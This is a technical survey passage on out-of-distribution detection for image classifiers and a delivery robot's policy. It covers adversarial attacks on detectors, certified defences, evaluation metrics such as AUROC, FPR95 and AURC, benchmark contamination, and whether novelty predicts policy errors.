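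Relative Mahalanobis distance ignores directions that don't separate the classes, so in the earlier two-class example the point (3, 1000) scores the same as the centre of a class. The plain distance can also fail if moving along the ray switches off the hidden units that feed the features, because the features then stop changing.

An engineer can test for this without OOD data by multiplying calibration inputs by 2, 10 and 100 and checking that the score keeps rising. Checking each raw sensor value against its range in the training log would also catch the millimetre error, and doesn't depend on the network.

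### Training on noise and outliers

Hein and colleagues tried to lower the confidence by training on noise. They add a term to the usual loss,

L = L_ID + λ E_z[ max_k log p_k(z) ],

where L_ID is the ordinary classification loss and z is a random noise image. The second term is smallest when the network gives all classes equal probability. A stronger version, ACET, replaces each noise image during training with the nearby image that gets the highest confidence. The table gives AUROCs for the softmax score on CIFAR-10 networks.

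| OOD images | Ordinary training | Noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| House numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |

Noise training made noise easy to recognise and helped with house numbers, without reducing accuracy. It did not help with CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training data. The theorem still holds for the retrained networks. The ACET network reached 99.9% confidence at a median factor of 45 instead of 8.1, so it still became overconfident, but further from the training data.

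Outlier exposure (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich) replaces the noise with a large collection of real images and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over them. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) used 50 million small photographs as outliers for a CIFAR-10 network. The AUROC rose from 0.843 to 0.924 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.877 to 0.976 on house numbers, while accuracy stayed at about 90%. Li and colleagues found that this kind of training does worse under covariate shift, which ordinary test accuracy doesn't show.

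If the delivery robot's engineers used outdoor photographs as outliers, the policy would learn to give its four actions equal probability outdoors. A robot that samples its actions would then move at random in the courtyard unless the alarm stopped it first.

### Two aims of an attack

In the standard threat model, an attacker may change every pixel of an image by at most a small amount ε. In an 8-bit image, ε = 1/255 is one brightness step, and ε = 8/255 is about 3% of the range, which people barely notice. Testers usually assume that the attacker knows the network and the detector completely, because a detector that withstands this attacker will also withstand a less informed one. Secrecy also gives limited protection. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports that changes made to disrupt one game-playing policy often disrupt another trained on the same game.

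The attacker may want an OOD input to pass as ID, so that the delivery robot drives into the courtyard without an alarm, or an ID input to trigger an alarm, so that the robot keeps stopping in an ordinary corridor.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should withstand the false-alarm attack. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, defend only against attacks on OOD inputs. They argue that a slightly altered ID image may be highly atypical, in which case an alarm is reasonable. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) objects that treating attacked ID images as OOD causes many needless alarms. For a policy, the answer depends on how the altered image affects the action. If it also makes the robot turn the wrong way, the operator wants the alarm.

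### How far detectors fall

*Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) tested ODIN and a classifier trained to be uncertain on synthetic outliers. These detectors caught close to 85% of ordinary OOD images but missed up to 99.8% of OOD images altered to make the classifier choose a particular class with high confidence. A follow-up, *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020), tested six detectors with attacks on the detection itself and found a trade-off between OOD detection and training the classifier to resist attacks.

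Better features did not solve the problem. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, used a large vision transformer of the kind that had matched humans at telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. He altered 128 of the CIFAR-10 images by at most one brightness step per pixel.

| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.943 | 0.275 |
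| Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| Similarity to class names (CLIP, an image–text model) | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

On three of the four scores, the altered images usually looked more familiar than images of the training classes. Relative Mahalanobis was the most robust, though its advantage shrank with larger changes to the images. Averaging several detectors also helped.

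*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested detectors against image changes of up to 8/255 and averaged the results over eight OOD datasets. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-100, relative Mahalanobis fell from 0.915 to 0.361 when the attack altered only the OOD images, and to 0.037 when it also altered the ID images.

### Training against attacks

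The most common defence is adversarial training, which alters the training images in the worst way the threat model allows and trains the network on the results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, apply it to both groups of images. Their method, ALOE, minimises

E_ID[ max_δ L(x + δ, y) ] + λ E_OOD[ max_δ L(x + δ, uniform) ],

where L is the classification loss and δ is a change of at most ε per pixel. The first term asks for the right label on altered ID images, and the second for equal probabilities on altered outliers. Chen and colleagues reported AUROC gains of 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.59% on CIFAR-100.

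These gains disappeared in a harder test. The table gives the AUROCs that Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with changes of 8/255. ATOM is an earlier defence that protects only against altered OOD images, and ATD is their own method.

| Detector | No attack | ID altered | OOD altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis on a transformer | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
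| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ALOE, softmax score | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

Altering both groups effectively doubles the attacker's budget, so the last column is the hardest case. ATD trains a separate network to tell ID from OOD, using altered ID images, altered real outliers, and artificial outliers that a generator produces as feature vectors. The features come from a classifier that has already undergone adversarial training. With a standard classifier's features, the AUROC with both groups altered was only 0.029. On CIFAR-100, ATD reached 0.553 in that column, barely better than chance.

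Earlier defences had looked better because their tests were weak. ALOE's evaluation on CIFAR-10 used changes of 1/255. Another defence, OSAD, had been tested only against attacks on the classifier's label. Its AUROC was 0.813 under those attacks but 0.544 when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detector itself.

The search for a harmful change can also fail because a network trained to be uncertain on outliers can have a completely flat output around them. The search then has no direction to follow, and the network appears robust. In 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.880 for ACET on attacked house numbers. A year later, Meinke and colleagues measured 0.046 with another network, other outliers and stronger tests. They also found that training with ACET could give inconsistent results. An AUROC under attack is therefore only an upper limit on what a detector can guarantee,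 because a better attack may lower it.

Adversarial training can also lower the network's accuracy on its main task. In tests by Meinke and colleagues, a CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy fell from 77% to 73% with ACET and to 68% with ATOM.

### Certified bounds

A certificate replaces the search for a harmful change with a proof that none exists within the limit ε. Bitterwolf and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, and an attacker can change each input by up to 0.01. Without an attack, the output is 0.4. With one, it can be as high as 2 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.19 = 0.45 or as low as 2 × 0.49 − 3 × 0.21 = 0.35. The next layer takes this range as its input, and the calculation repeats layer by layer up to the logits.

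If u_kl is the resulting upper bound on the gap between logits k and l, no allowed change can raise the top probability above

max_k 1 / (1 + Σ_(l≠k) exp(−u_kl)).

If a policy has four actions and every gap between logits is at most 0.5, the top probability can't exceed about 0.35 anywhere in the ball of altered images. The method, GOOD, trains the network to make this bound small around outliers. In one example, it guaranteed that a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence would stay below 22.7% for every image within 0.01 of a photograph of a chimpanzee. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%.

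The guarantee worsens detection of near OOD inputs when there is no attack. When Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the bound to every outlier, the CIFAR-10 network had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.542 on CIFAR-100, but its AUROC without an attack was 0.700, compared with 0.924 for outlier exposure. Applying the bound to only the easiest 80% of outliers lowered the guaranteed AUROC to 0.423 and raised the AUROC without an attack to 0.856. The ranges also widen with each layer, so GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks, which limits accuracy.

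ProoD, from Meinke and colleagues, avoids most of this cost by giving the proof to a small separate network. This discriminator estimates the probability d(x) that the input is ID, and the final output is

p(y|x) = d(x) · p_f(y|x) + (1 − d(x)) / K,

where p_f is an ordinary classifier of any size and K is the number of classes. Even if an attack makes p_f completely certain, the output can't exceed d(x) + (1 − d(x))/K. With four actions and a certified limit of 0.2 on d(x), that is 0.40. The table compares methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as OOD data and changes of up to 0.01.

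| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, strongest attack found | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns. These are nearly equal for ProoD, so no future attack of this size can do much more damage. ProoD also fixes the overconfidence along the ray. The last layer of its discriminator has only negative weights, and the features they multiply can't be negative. As those features grow, d(x) goes to 0 and every class gets probability 1/K. The proof requires the features to keep changing along the ray, which was true in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

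The guaranteed AUROC is still close to chance, and it is a poor guide to how an alarm with a fixed threshold would perform. Meinke and colleagues report that neither ProoD nor any other method they compared could certify a useful detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The certificate also covers only attacks that make small changes to each pixel of an OOD input. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) searched other variations of an image for the outliers that detectors handled worst. All ten detectors it tested got notably worse under more than one kind of variation, and GOOD and ACET were vulnerable to affine changes, such as rotating or stretching the image.

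Smoothing can also provide a certificate. It scores many copies of the input with random noise added and combines the results. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of these copies, so the combined result can move only a limited amount. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) certifies detection this way for any architecture and without extra training. Its certificate covers changes limited in total size rather than in size per pixel. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) continues this line of work. Scoring many copies takes time, which matters for a robot with 20 milliseconds per step.

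### Adversarial opponents

An attacker can seldom edit the pixels that reach a robot's policy, but they can act in front of its camera. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave and colleagues (2019) studied such attacks in simulated games between two robots, such as a kicker and a goalkeeper. They fixed the victim's policy and trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent could alter the victim's observations only by moving its own body. It succeeded by taking up positions that disrupted the victim's policy, and victims were more vulnerable in games with more dimensions.

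To find out why, Gleave and colleagues recorded the activations of the victim's network over 20,000 time steps against each of several opponents. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, a density model made of 20 bell-shaped clusters, to the activations from games against a normal opponent, then used it to score the activations from the other games. The adversarial opponent produced activations that differed substantially from the normal ones. The density model serves as a feature-based novelty detector, and its scores changed under attack.

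That is encouraging for a monitor, because the policy's own features contained evidence that something was wrong. But the opponent had trained only to win, not to keep the victim's activations ordinary, and OSAD also looked robust until the attack targeted the detector. A stricter test would first put the density model in place, with a threshold from normal games, and then train the opponent to win without raising the alarm. The test should also include clumsy and random opponents, since a monitor that raises an alarm at every unusual player would stop many games the victim was about to win.

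## Measuring detector performance and judging benchmarks

Most of the results so far, with or without an attacker, are AUROCs. The AUROC is the detection rate averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. In the upper half of that range, the delivery robot would stop for more than half of its ordinary images. An operator runs a detector at one threshold, so researchers also report measures that depend on the threshold or on the mix of inputs.

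### FPR95 and its two meanings

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, and lower is better. What it measures depends on which inputs count as positive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that papers differ in this choice and that some don't state it.

- If OOD inputs are positive, the threshold catches 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise an alarm. Zhang and colleagues use this meaning in OpenOOD v1.5.
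- If ID inputs are positive, the threshold lets 95% of them through, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that also get through. Li and colleagues use this meaning. An FPR95 of 60% is then a detection rate of 40% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Suppose two detectors each score 1,000 corridor images and 100 OOD images. Detector A scores 80 of the OOD images above every corridor image and the other 20 below every corridor image. Detector B scores every OOD image above the same 900 corridor images and below the other 100.

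| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| FPR95, ID positive (OOD images missed) | 20% | 100% |
| FPR95, OOD positive (corridor images flagged) | 100% | 10% |
| AUPR, OOD positive, 100 OOD images | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| AUPR, OOD positive, 1,000 OOD images | 0.89 | 0.76 |

B has the higher AUROC, but A does better at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate only 50 corridor images may raise an alarm, and with B, 100 corridor images score above every OOD image, so B catches no OOD images. A catches 80 of the 100. The other kind of FPR95, the false-alarm rate when 95% of OOD images are caught, favors B, because catching 95 OOD images with A requires a threshold below every corridor image. For a robot that has to keep false alarms rare, A is the better detector, unless the 20 OOD images it misses all show the same hazard.

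### AUPR and base rates

The last two rows of the table give the area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPR. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the detection rate. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. The AUPR averages precision over all recall values. Some papers also report the AUPR with ID inputs as the positive class, which gives a different number.

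Unlike the AUROC, the AUPR depends on the ratio of OOD to in-distribution inputs. The last row has ten times as many OOD images, with the same distribution of scores for each detector. The AUROCs don't change, but B's AUPR rises from 0.31 to 0.76. A detector that assigns random scores has an AUPR equal to the share of positive inputs, which is 0.5 for a balanced test set and 0.001 if one input in 1,000 is OOD.

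The share of OOD inputs is called the base rate. If it is π, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose d is 95%, f is 5% and one image in 1,000 is OOD. At ten images a second, the delivery robot records 100,000 images in under three hours. Of these, 100 are OOD, and 95 of those trigger an alarm. Of the 99,900 ordinary images, 4,995 also trigger one. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are correct.

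Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real, but cutting the false-alarm rate would. With the same detection rate, about 9% of alarms are real at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 49% at 0.1% and 90% at 0.01%. Low false-alarm rates are hard to verify because seeing no alarms on 3,000 independent ordinary images only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1%.

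Benchmarks have far higher base rates of OOD inputs than most deployments. OpenOOD v1.5 pairs 45,000 ID test images from ImageNet-1K with a near-OOD set of 49,000. At that ratio, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. *One Model, Many Behaviors* treats the base rate, π, as unknown at deployment, but engineers can still calculate precision at the highest and lowest base rates they consider plausible.

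### One threshold for every kind of OOD data

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that standard evaluations treat each OOD dataset as a separate problem. Setting the threshold to catch 95% of each dataset gives a different threshold for each one. A deployed detector has only one threshold, and nobody knows in advance which kind of OOD input will come.

On a CIFAR-10 network, the detector ODIN missed 18.5% of house-number images and raised false alarms on 18.5% of CIFAR-10 images when its threshold was chosen for house numbers. With a single threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it missed 51% of the house numbers but only 4% of the small photographs in TinyImageNet. The study reporting these results recommends setting the threshold on in-distribution data or on a separate out-of-distribution validation set, then keeping it for every test set.

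Their second objection is that the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Two detectors can both reach an AUROC of 1 when one leaves a wide gap between ID and OOD scores and the other leaves almost none. They expect the second detector to be more sensitive to the choice of threshold, and propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) to measure the difference. For scores between 0 and 1, it is

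AUTC = (AUFPR + AUFNR) / 2,

where AUFPR is the area under the false-alarm rate, plotted against the threshold, and AUFNR is the area under the share of missed OOD inputs. A value of 0 is ideal, and a detector with no separation gets 0.5.

These areas have a simple form. The first equals the average ID score, m_ID, and the second equals 1 minus the average OOD score, m_OOD. Therefore

AUTC = ½ [1 − (m_OOD − m_ID)].

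The AUTC depends only on the gap between the average ID score and the average OOD score, so rescaling the scores changes it. If every ID input scores 0.1 and every OOD input 0.2, the AUTC is 0.45, although a threshold of 0.15 makes no errors. Stretching the scores to 0 and 1 lowers the AUTC to 0, though the detector separates the inputs no better than before. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list this sensitivity as a limitation, along with the equal weight the AUTC gives to both kinds of error.

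In the paper's own results on TinyImageNet, a second detector called SNGP had a better AUTC than ODIN (0.26 against 0.34), mainly because it gave ID images scores close to 0. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, however, SNGP missed 14% of the OOD images, while ODIN missed 4%. A conformal threshold uses only the ranks of the calibration scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change its alarms. The case for using a single threshold is therefore stronger than the case for AUTC.

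### Known objects hidden in OOD test sets

Even a perfect measure gives a wrong result if the labels are wrong. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K, looking for objects from its 1,000 classes. They found two kinds of contamination. Some test classes overlap with an ImageNet-1K class, as "hayfield" does with "hay". Other test images happen to contain an object from an ImageNet-1K class, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of a texture collection.

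The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, gives the AUROC a detector would get if it separated truly OOD images from ID images perfectly and scored the hidden ID images like any other ID images.

| OOD test set | Images with a known object | Highest AUROC for a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.703 |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.715 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.792 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.872 |
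| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.899 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.976 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.988 |

The errors penalise good networks most. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer confidently recognised a roadside pole, which is a known class, and the evaluation counted this as a miss. A weaker network overlooked the pole, gave a low confidence and was credited with detecting an OOD image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the transformer's FPR95 (with ID positive) fell by 26 percentage points for softmax and by 33 for the Mahalanobis distance, so contamination had also hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

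NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), a replacement test set, has 5,879 images in 64 classes. The researchers checked every image themselves and discarded any that was unclear or partly showed a known object. ImageNet-OOD, from the same year, also tries to remove the change in image source.

Reporting results for each NINCO class separately shows failures that an average hides. The best combination, the Mahalanobis distance on a pre-trained transformer, missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it classified as bagels. A similar transformer with labels for 21,000 classes recognised 92% of the seals as fur seals, so they are distinguishable.

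Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 sets of simple artificial images that any detector should catch, and counted a detector as failing a test if it missed more than 10% of a set. The Mahalanobis distance caught every black, white and grey image on that transformer but missed all of them on a convolutional network, with or without the same pre-training. ViM and both versions of the Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. For the delivery robot, whose camera may fail and send a uniform frame, this quick test could matter more than the average over natural photographs.

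### Small images, easy outliers and leaked test data

Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers and found that they did not choose test sets consistently. Most of the commonly used OOD sets were far OOD, which may be one reason near-OOD detection has improved more slowly. Two popular sets contained obvious artefacts from resizing, so a detector could recognise the artefacts instead of the content.

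Some papers, including ODIN's, also tuned their method on the OOD datasets used for the final test, and some even trained on them. The first version of OpenOOD had a related fault. Its training outliers shared classes with the test sets, so a method trained on those outliers could learn the test classes directly, which turns detection into ordinary classification.

OpenOOD v1.5 uses fixed test sets and draws OOD images for training, validation and testing from separate classes. It covers about 40 methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Two further benchmarks count covariate-shifted images as in-distribution. Zhang and colleagues train every network three times, except on ImageNet-1K. The table gives AUROCs for five scores on convolutional networks.

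| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

No method performed best in every setting. ASH, which simplifies late activations, was the worst of these five on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet-1K, so a method's ranking on 32-by-32-pixel images is a poor guide to its ranking on larger ones. ASH also did much worse on transformers. When the ID test data included corrupted and restyled images, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K, and softmax fell from 0.760 to 0.608.

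The near-OOD column for ImageNet-1K averages scores on NINCO and SSB-hard. If 41.6% of SSB-hard images show known objects, a perfect detector would average only about 0.90, so the gap between 0.78 and 1 overstates the remaining room for improvement.

The benchmark covers classifiers, but Zhang and colleagues also tried three logit-based scores on a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face. The OOD data were textures and scenes, which look nothing like faces, yet the AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.64. They present the results as evidence that the framework carries over to other tasks, because at least one score beat chance on each OOD set. For someone who wants to monitor a policy, the weak AUROCs are more informative than the fact that the code runs on another task.

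### Fifty-six training recipes

Most comparisons of detectors use one or a few trained networks. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger compared 56 networks with the same architecture (ResNet-50, a common convolutional network) and training data (ImageNet) but different training recipes. The recipes differ in how training images are altered, whether the network is trained against attacks, how it is pre-trained and how long it is trained. The researchers ran 21 detectors on each network with eight OOD sets, and retuned the detectors' settings for each network on separate validation data.

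Detection improved with classifier accuracy only up to the standard network's 76%, although many researchers had assumed that a more accurate classifier is a better basis for detection. Averaged over all the detectors, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that level and −0.08 above it. Most of the networks below 76% had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy. Krumpl and his co-authors describe the trend above 76% as a decline, but so small a correlation mainly shows that further accuracy no longer predicts detection.

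The choice of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of recipe and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. Without the near-OOD sets, this share rose to 33%. A detector's result on one network is thus weak evidence of how it will perform on another, even when the architecture and the data are the same.

SCALE, which rescales late activations, had the best average rank (5.15 out of 21). But SCALE, ASH and ReAct (which clips unusually high activations) did best or nearly best on the standard training recipe, where researchers usually develop and test detectors. Recipes that blend pairs of training images change the activations these methods depend on. GRAM, a 2020 method that uses correlations between activations at several layers, ranked a little lower on average (6.54) but scored only 1.7 points lower on the other recipes than on the standard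 one. Krumpl and his co-authors recommend such statistical or distance-based scores for networks with unusual training.

A policy trained by imitation or reinforcement learning differs from all 56 networks, so its engineers should compare several detection scores on their own network and repeat the comparison when they change how they train it.

### Reading a claimed result

Suppose a supplier offers the delivery robot's engineers a detector with "an FPR95 of 8%". They would need answers to five questions.

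1. Which shift does the figure cover? The test sets may be near or far OOD, may mix new classes with new styles and may contain known objects. If the test used faults injected into a running policy, the supplier should have compared faulty and clean runs at matched time steps.
2. Whose threshold is it? The figure could mean that 8% of ordinary images raise an alarm or that 8% of OOD images are missed. If the threshold came from the test data, the engineers can't reproduce it in their building.
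3. What base rate applies? With one OOD image in 1,000, a detector that catches 95% of them and flags 8% of ordinary images would be right about 1.2% of the time it raises an alarm.
4. How many training seeds, and how many recipes, did the supplier try? On CIFAR-10's far-OOD sets, the energy score led softmax by 0.005 in OpenOOD v1.5, but its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.009 over three training runs.
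5. What did the supplier tune, and on what data? Settings, stopping points and training outliers should all come from data that shares no classes with the test set. Otherwise the engineers should expect worse results on hazards that the supplier did not have in mind.

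## Checking whether novelty predicts the policy's errors

A detector can do well on every measure described so far and still predict the policy's mistakes poorly. Benchmarks label each input as ID or OOD, but an operator wants to know whether the policy will handle it correctly. To check how well novelty predicts errors, engineers also need to label each input by whether the policy acted acceptably.

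### The novelty–error table

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers label 1,000 inputs in both ways.

| | Policy wrong | Policy right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Familiar | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

A perfect novelty detector raises an alarm on all 100 novel inputs and no others, so its AUROC for separating novel from in-distribution inputs is 1. But it catches only 10 of the 30 errors, and the other 90 alarms are on inputs the policy handles correctly. Its AUROC for separating errors from correct actions is about 0.62. Better novelty detection can't raise that figure, because the detector is already perfect at detecting novelty.

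Novelty somewhat predicts the policy's errors. The policy is wrong on 10% of novel inputs and 2.2% of familiar ones. But familiar inputs are so much more common that they still account for most of the errors. If an alarm always prevents the error it catches, the detector is worth running only when an error does more than ten times as much harm as an alarm.

The result depends heavily on how well the policy generalises. If the policy were wrong on 90 of the 100 novel inputs, the same detector would catch 90 of 110 errors, or 82%, and only one alarm in ten would be needless.

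Guérin and colleagues use the term "out-of-model-scope detection" for flagging exactly the inputs that a network gets wrong. Retraining changes which inputs those are, so the engineers have to fill in the table again after every update. If retraining cuts the errors on novel inputs from 10 to 5 and changes nothing else, the perfect novelty detector catches 5 of 25 errors instead of 10 of 30, so it becomes less useful even though the robot has improved.

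### Risk-coverage curves

The table describes one threshold, while a risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that raise no alarm, and risk is the policy's error rate on those inputs. At 100% coverage, the risk is the policy's ordinary error rate, which is 3% in this example. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage, and it also reduces risk if the score ranks errors above correct actions. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better.

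The next table compares four ways of ranking the 1,000 inputs. The confidence score is an invented but fairly ordinary example that places 20 of the 30 errors among its 100 highest scores. The areas for this score and the novelty detector are calculated assuming a random order within the 100 flagged inputs and within the other 900.

| Ranking | Errors among the top 100 | Risk at 90% coverage | AURC |
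|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Perfect novelty detector | 10 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary confidence score | 20 | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Perfect error detector | 30 | 0% | 0.05% |

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) recommends AURC, rather than an AUROC for errors, as the main measure for any method that claims to detect a classifier's failures, because some methods change the classifier itself. A method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to spot, which raises its AUROC even though the user is worse off.

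One of their examples is ConfidNet, a network trained to estimate the probability that a classifier's answer is right. It had a better AUROC for errors than a baseline that averages softmax outputs over 50 passes with randomly disabled units. But training with randomly disabled units made the baseline's classifier more accurate. The baseline had a lower AURC on CIFAR-100 (6.7% versus 7.3%), so it left fewer silent errors overall.

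### Evidence from classifiers

Jaeger and colleagues object that the stated goal of most OOD detection papers is to catch a classifier's failures, but their experiments test something else. The usual test rewards a detector for accepting an ID image that the classifier gets wrong. It also leaves out covariate shifts, which cause many errors in practice.

Jaeger and colleagues ran detectors from several research communities on the same classifiers to measure the difference. Their tests included ordinary images, corrupted images, entirely new classes and unseen subclasses, such as a new kind of animal within a group the network knows. The table gives AURCs for a pre-trained transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

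| Score | Ordinary images | Unseen subclasses | Corrupted images | New classes (CIFAR-10) | New classes (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.4% | 7.0% | 6.9% | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Maximum logit | 2.4% | 8.6% | 7.9% | 22.6% | 45.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 2.1% | 15.8% | 8.3% | 21.9% | 47.0% |

The scores designed for OOD detection beat softmax only on new classes, where their advantage was small and inconsistent. On photographs from wildlife cameras, with some species held out of training, the Mahalanobis distance had a worse AURC than softmax (36.0% against 26.7%). On CIFAR-100, it trailed softmax most on unseen subclasses. These images look unfamiliar, but the network often puts them in the right group, so they belong in the cell of the table where the input is novel and the policy is right. Across all the datasets, no method consistently beat the softmax baselines.

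They also found that many earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax. When a network is very confident, the usual 32-bit precision rounds its top probability to exactly 1, which erases the ranking among those inputs. For their CIFAR-10 transformer, switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC for errors from 0.859 to 0.949. An engineer should make this change before concluding that a more complicated score is better.

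Medical images show the same split more sharply. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. The 478 OOD images contained a ruler or an annotation. Neither provides useful information about the disease, so the correct diagnosis is the same with or without it. The table gives AUROCs for one of their two network types.

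| Score | Finding rulers | Finding wrong skin diagnoses | Finding annotations | Finding wrong breast diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Maximum logit | 0.486 | 0.637 | 0.579 | 0.697 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.702 | 0.571 | 0.627 | 0.505 |

The feature-based scores were much better at finding the artefacts. On the ultrasound images, they were little better than chance at finding wrong diagnoses, while the softmax score did moderately well. The gap was smaller on skin images, and no score found errors reliably on either set.

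Anthony and Kamnitsas then edited the ruler or annotation out of each image and compared the diagnoses before and after. An artefact could make the network more confident, which explains why confidence-based scores missed it. Some diagnoses were correct only when the artefact was present. Discarding low-confidence predictions improved accuracy on the rest, but it also raised the share of these artefact-dependent correct diagnoses among the remaining OOD images.

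This is a reason not to judge a monitor by errors alone. A prediction that is correct because of a ruler in the image counts as a success in the novelty–error table, even though relying on the ruler may fail at another hospital. Filtering first by Mahalanobis distance and then by confidence left predictions that were more accurate and less affected by artefacts, but it rejected more images.

### Robot failures that look novel

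Unlike a classifier's error, a robot's error changes what its camera records next, so novelty can result from an error as well as cause one. Demonstrations for imitation learning are nearly all successes, so a dropped part or a half-folded towel will often look unfamiliar even if the robot started from an ordinary scene.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, use this property in FAIL-Detect, a monitor that learns only from successful runs. It reduces each observation, sometimes with the planned actions, to one score, and compares the score with a conformal band. Their most consistent score, logpZO, comes from a flow network that turns familiar observations into something close to Gaussian noise z. The score is

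s = ‖z‖².

This score keeps the Gaussian term of a flow's log density and drops the volume term, which had led a model trained on CIFAR-10 to assign high density to images of house numbers. Xu and colleagues dropped the volume term not because of that problem but because it is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

One study tested nine scores on four simulated manipulation tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. Using the best score for each setting gave an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because an engineer can't know the best score in advance. Alarms often coincided with visible mistakes, such as a part slipping from the gripper, so they could help stop the robot before it did more damage but came too late to prevent the slip.

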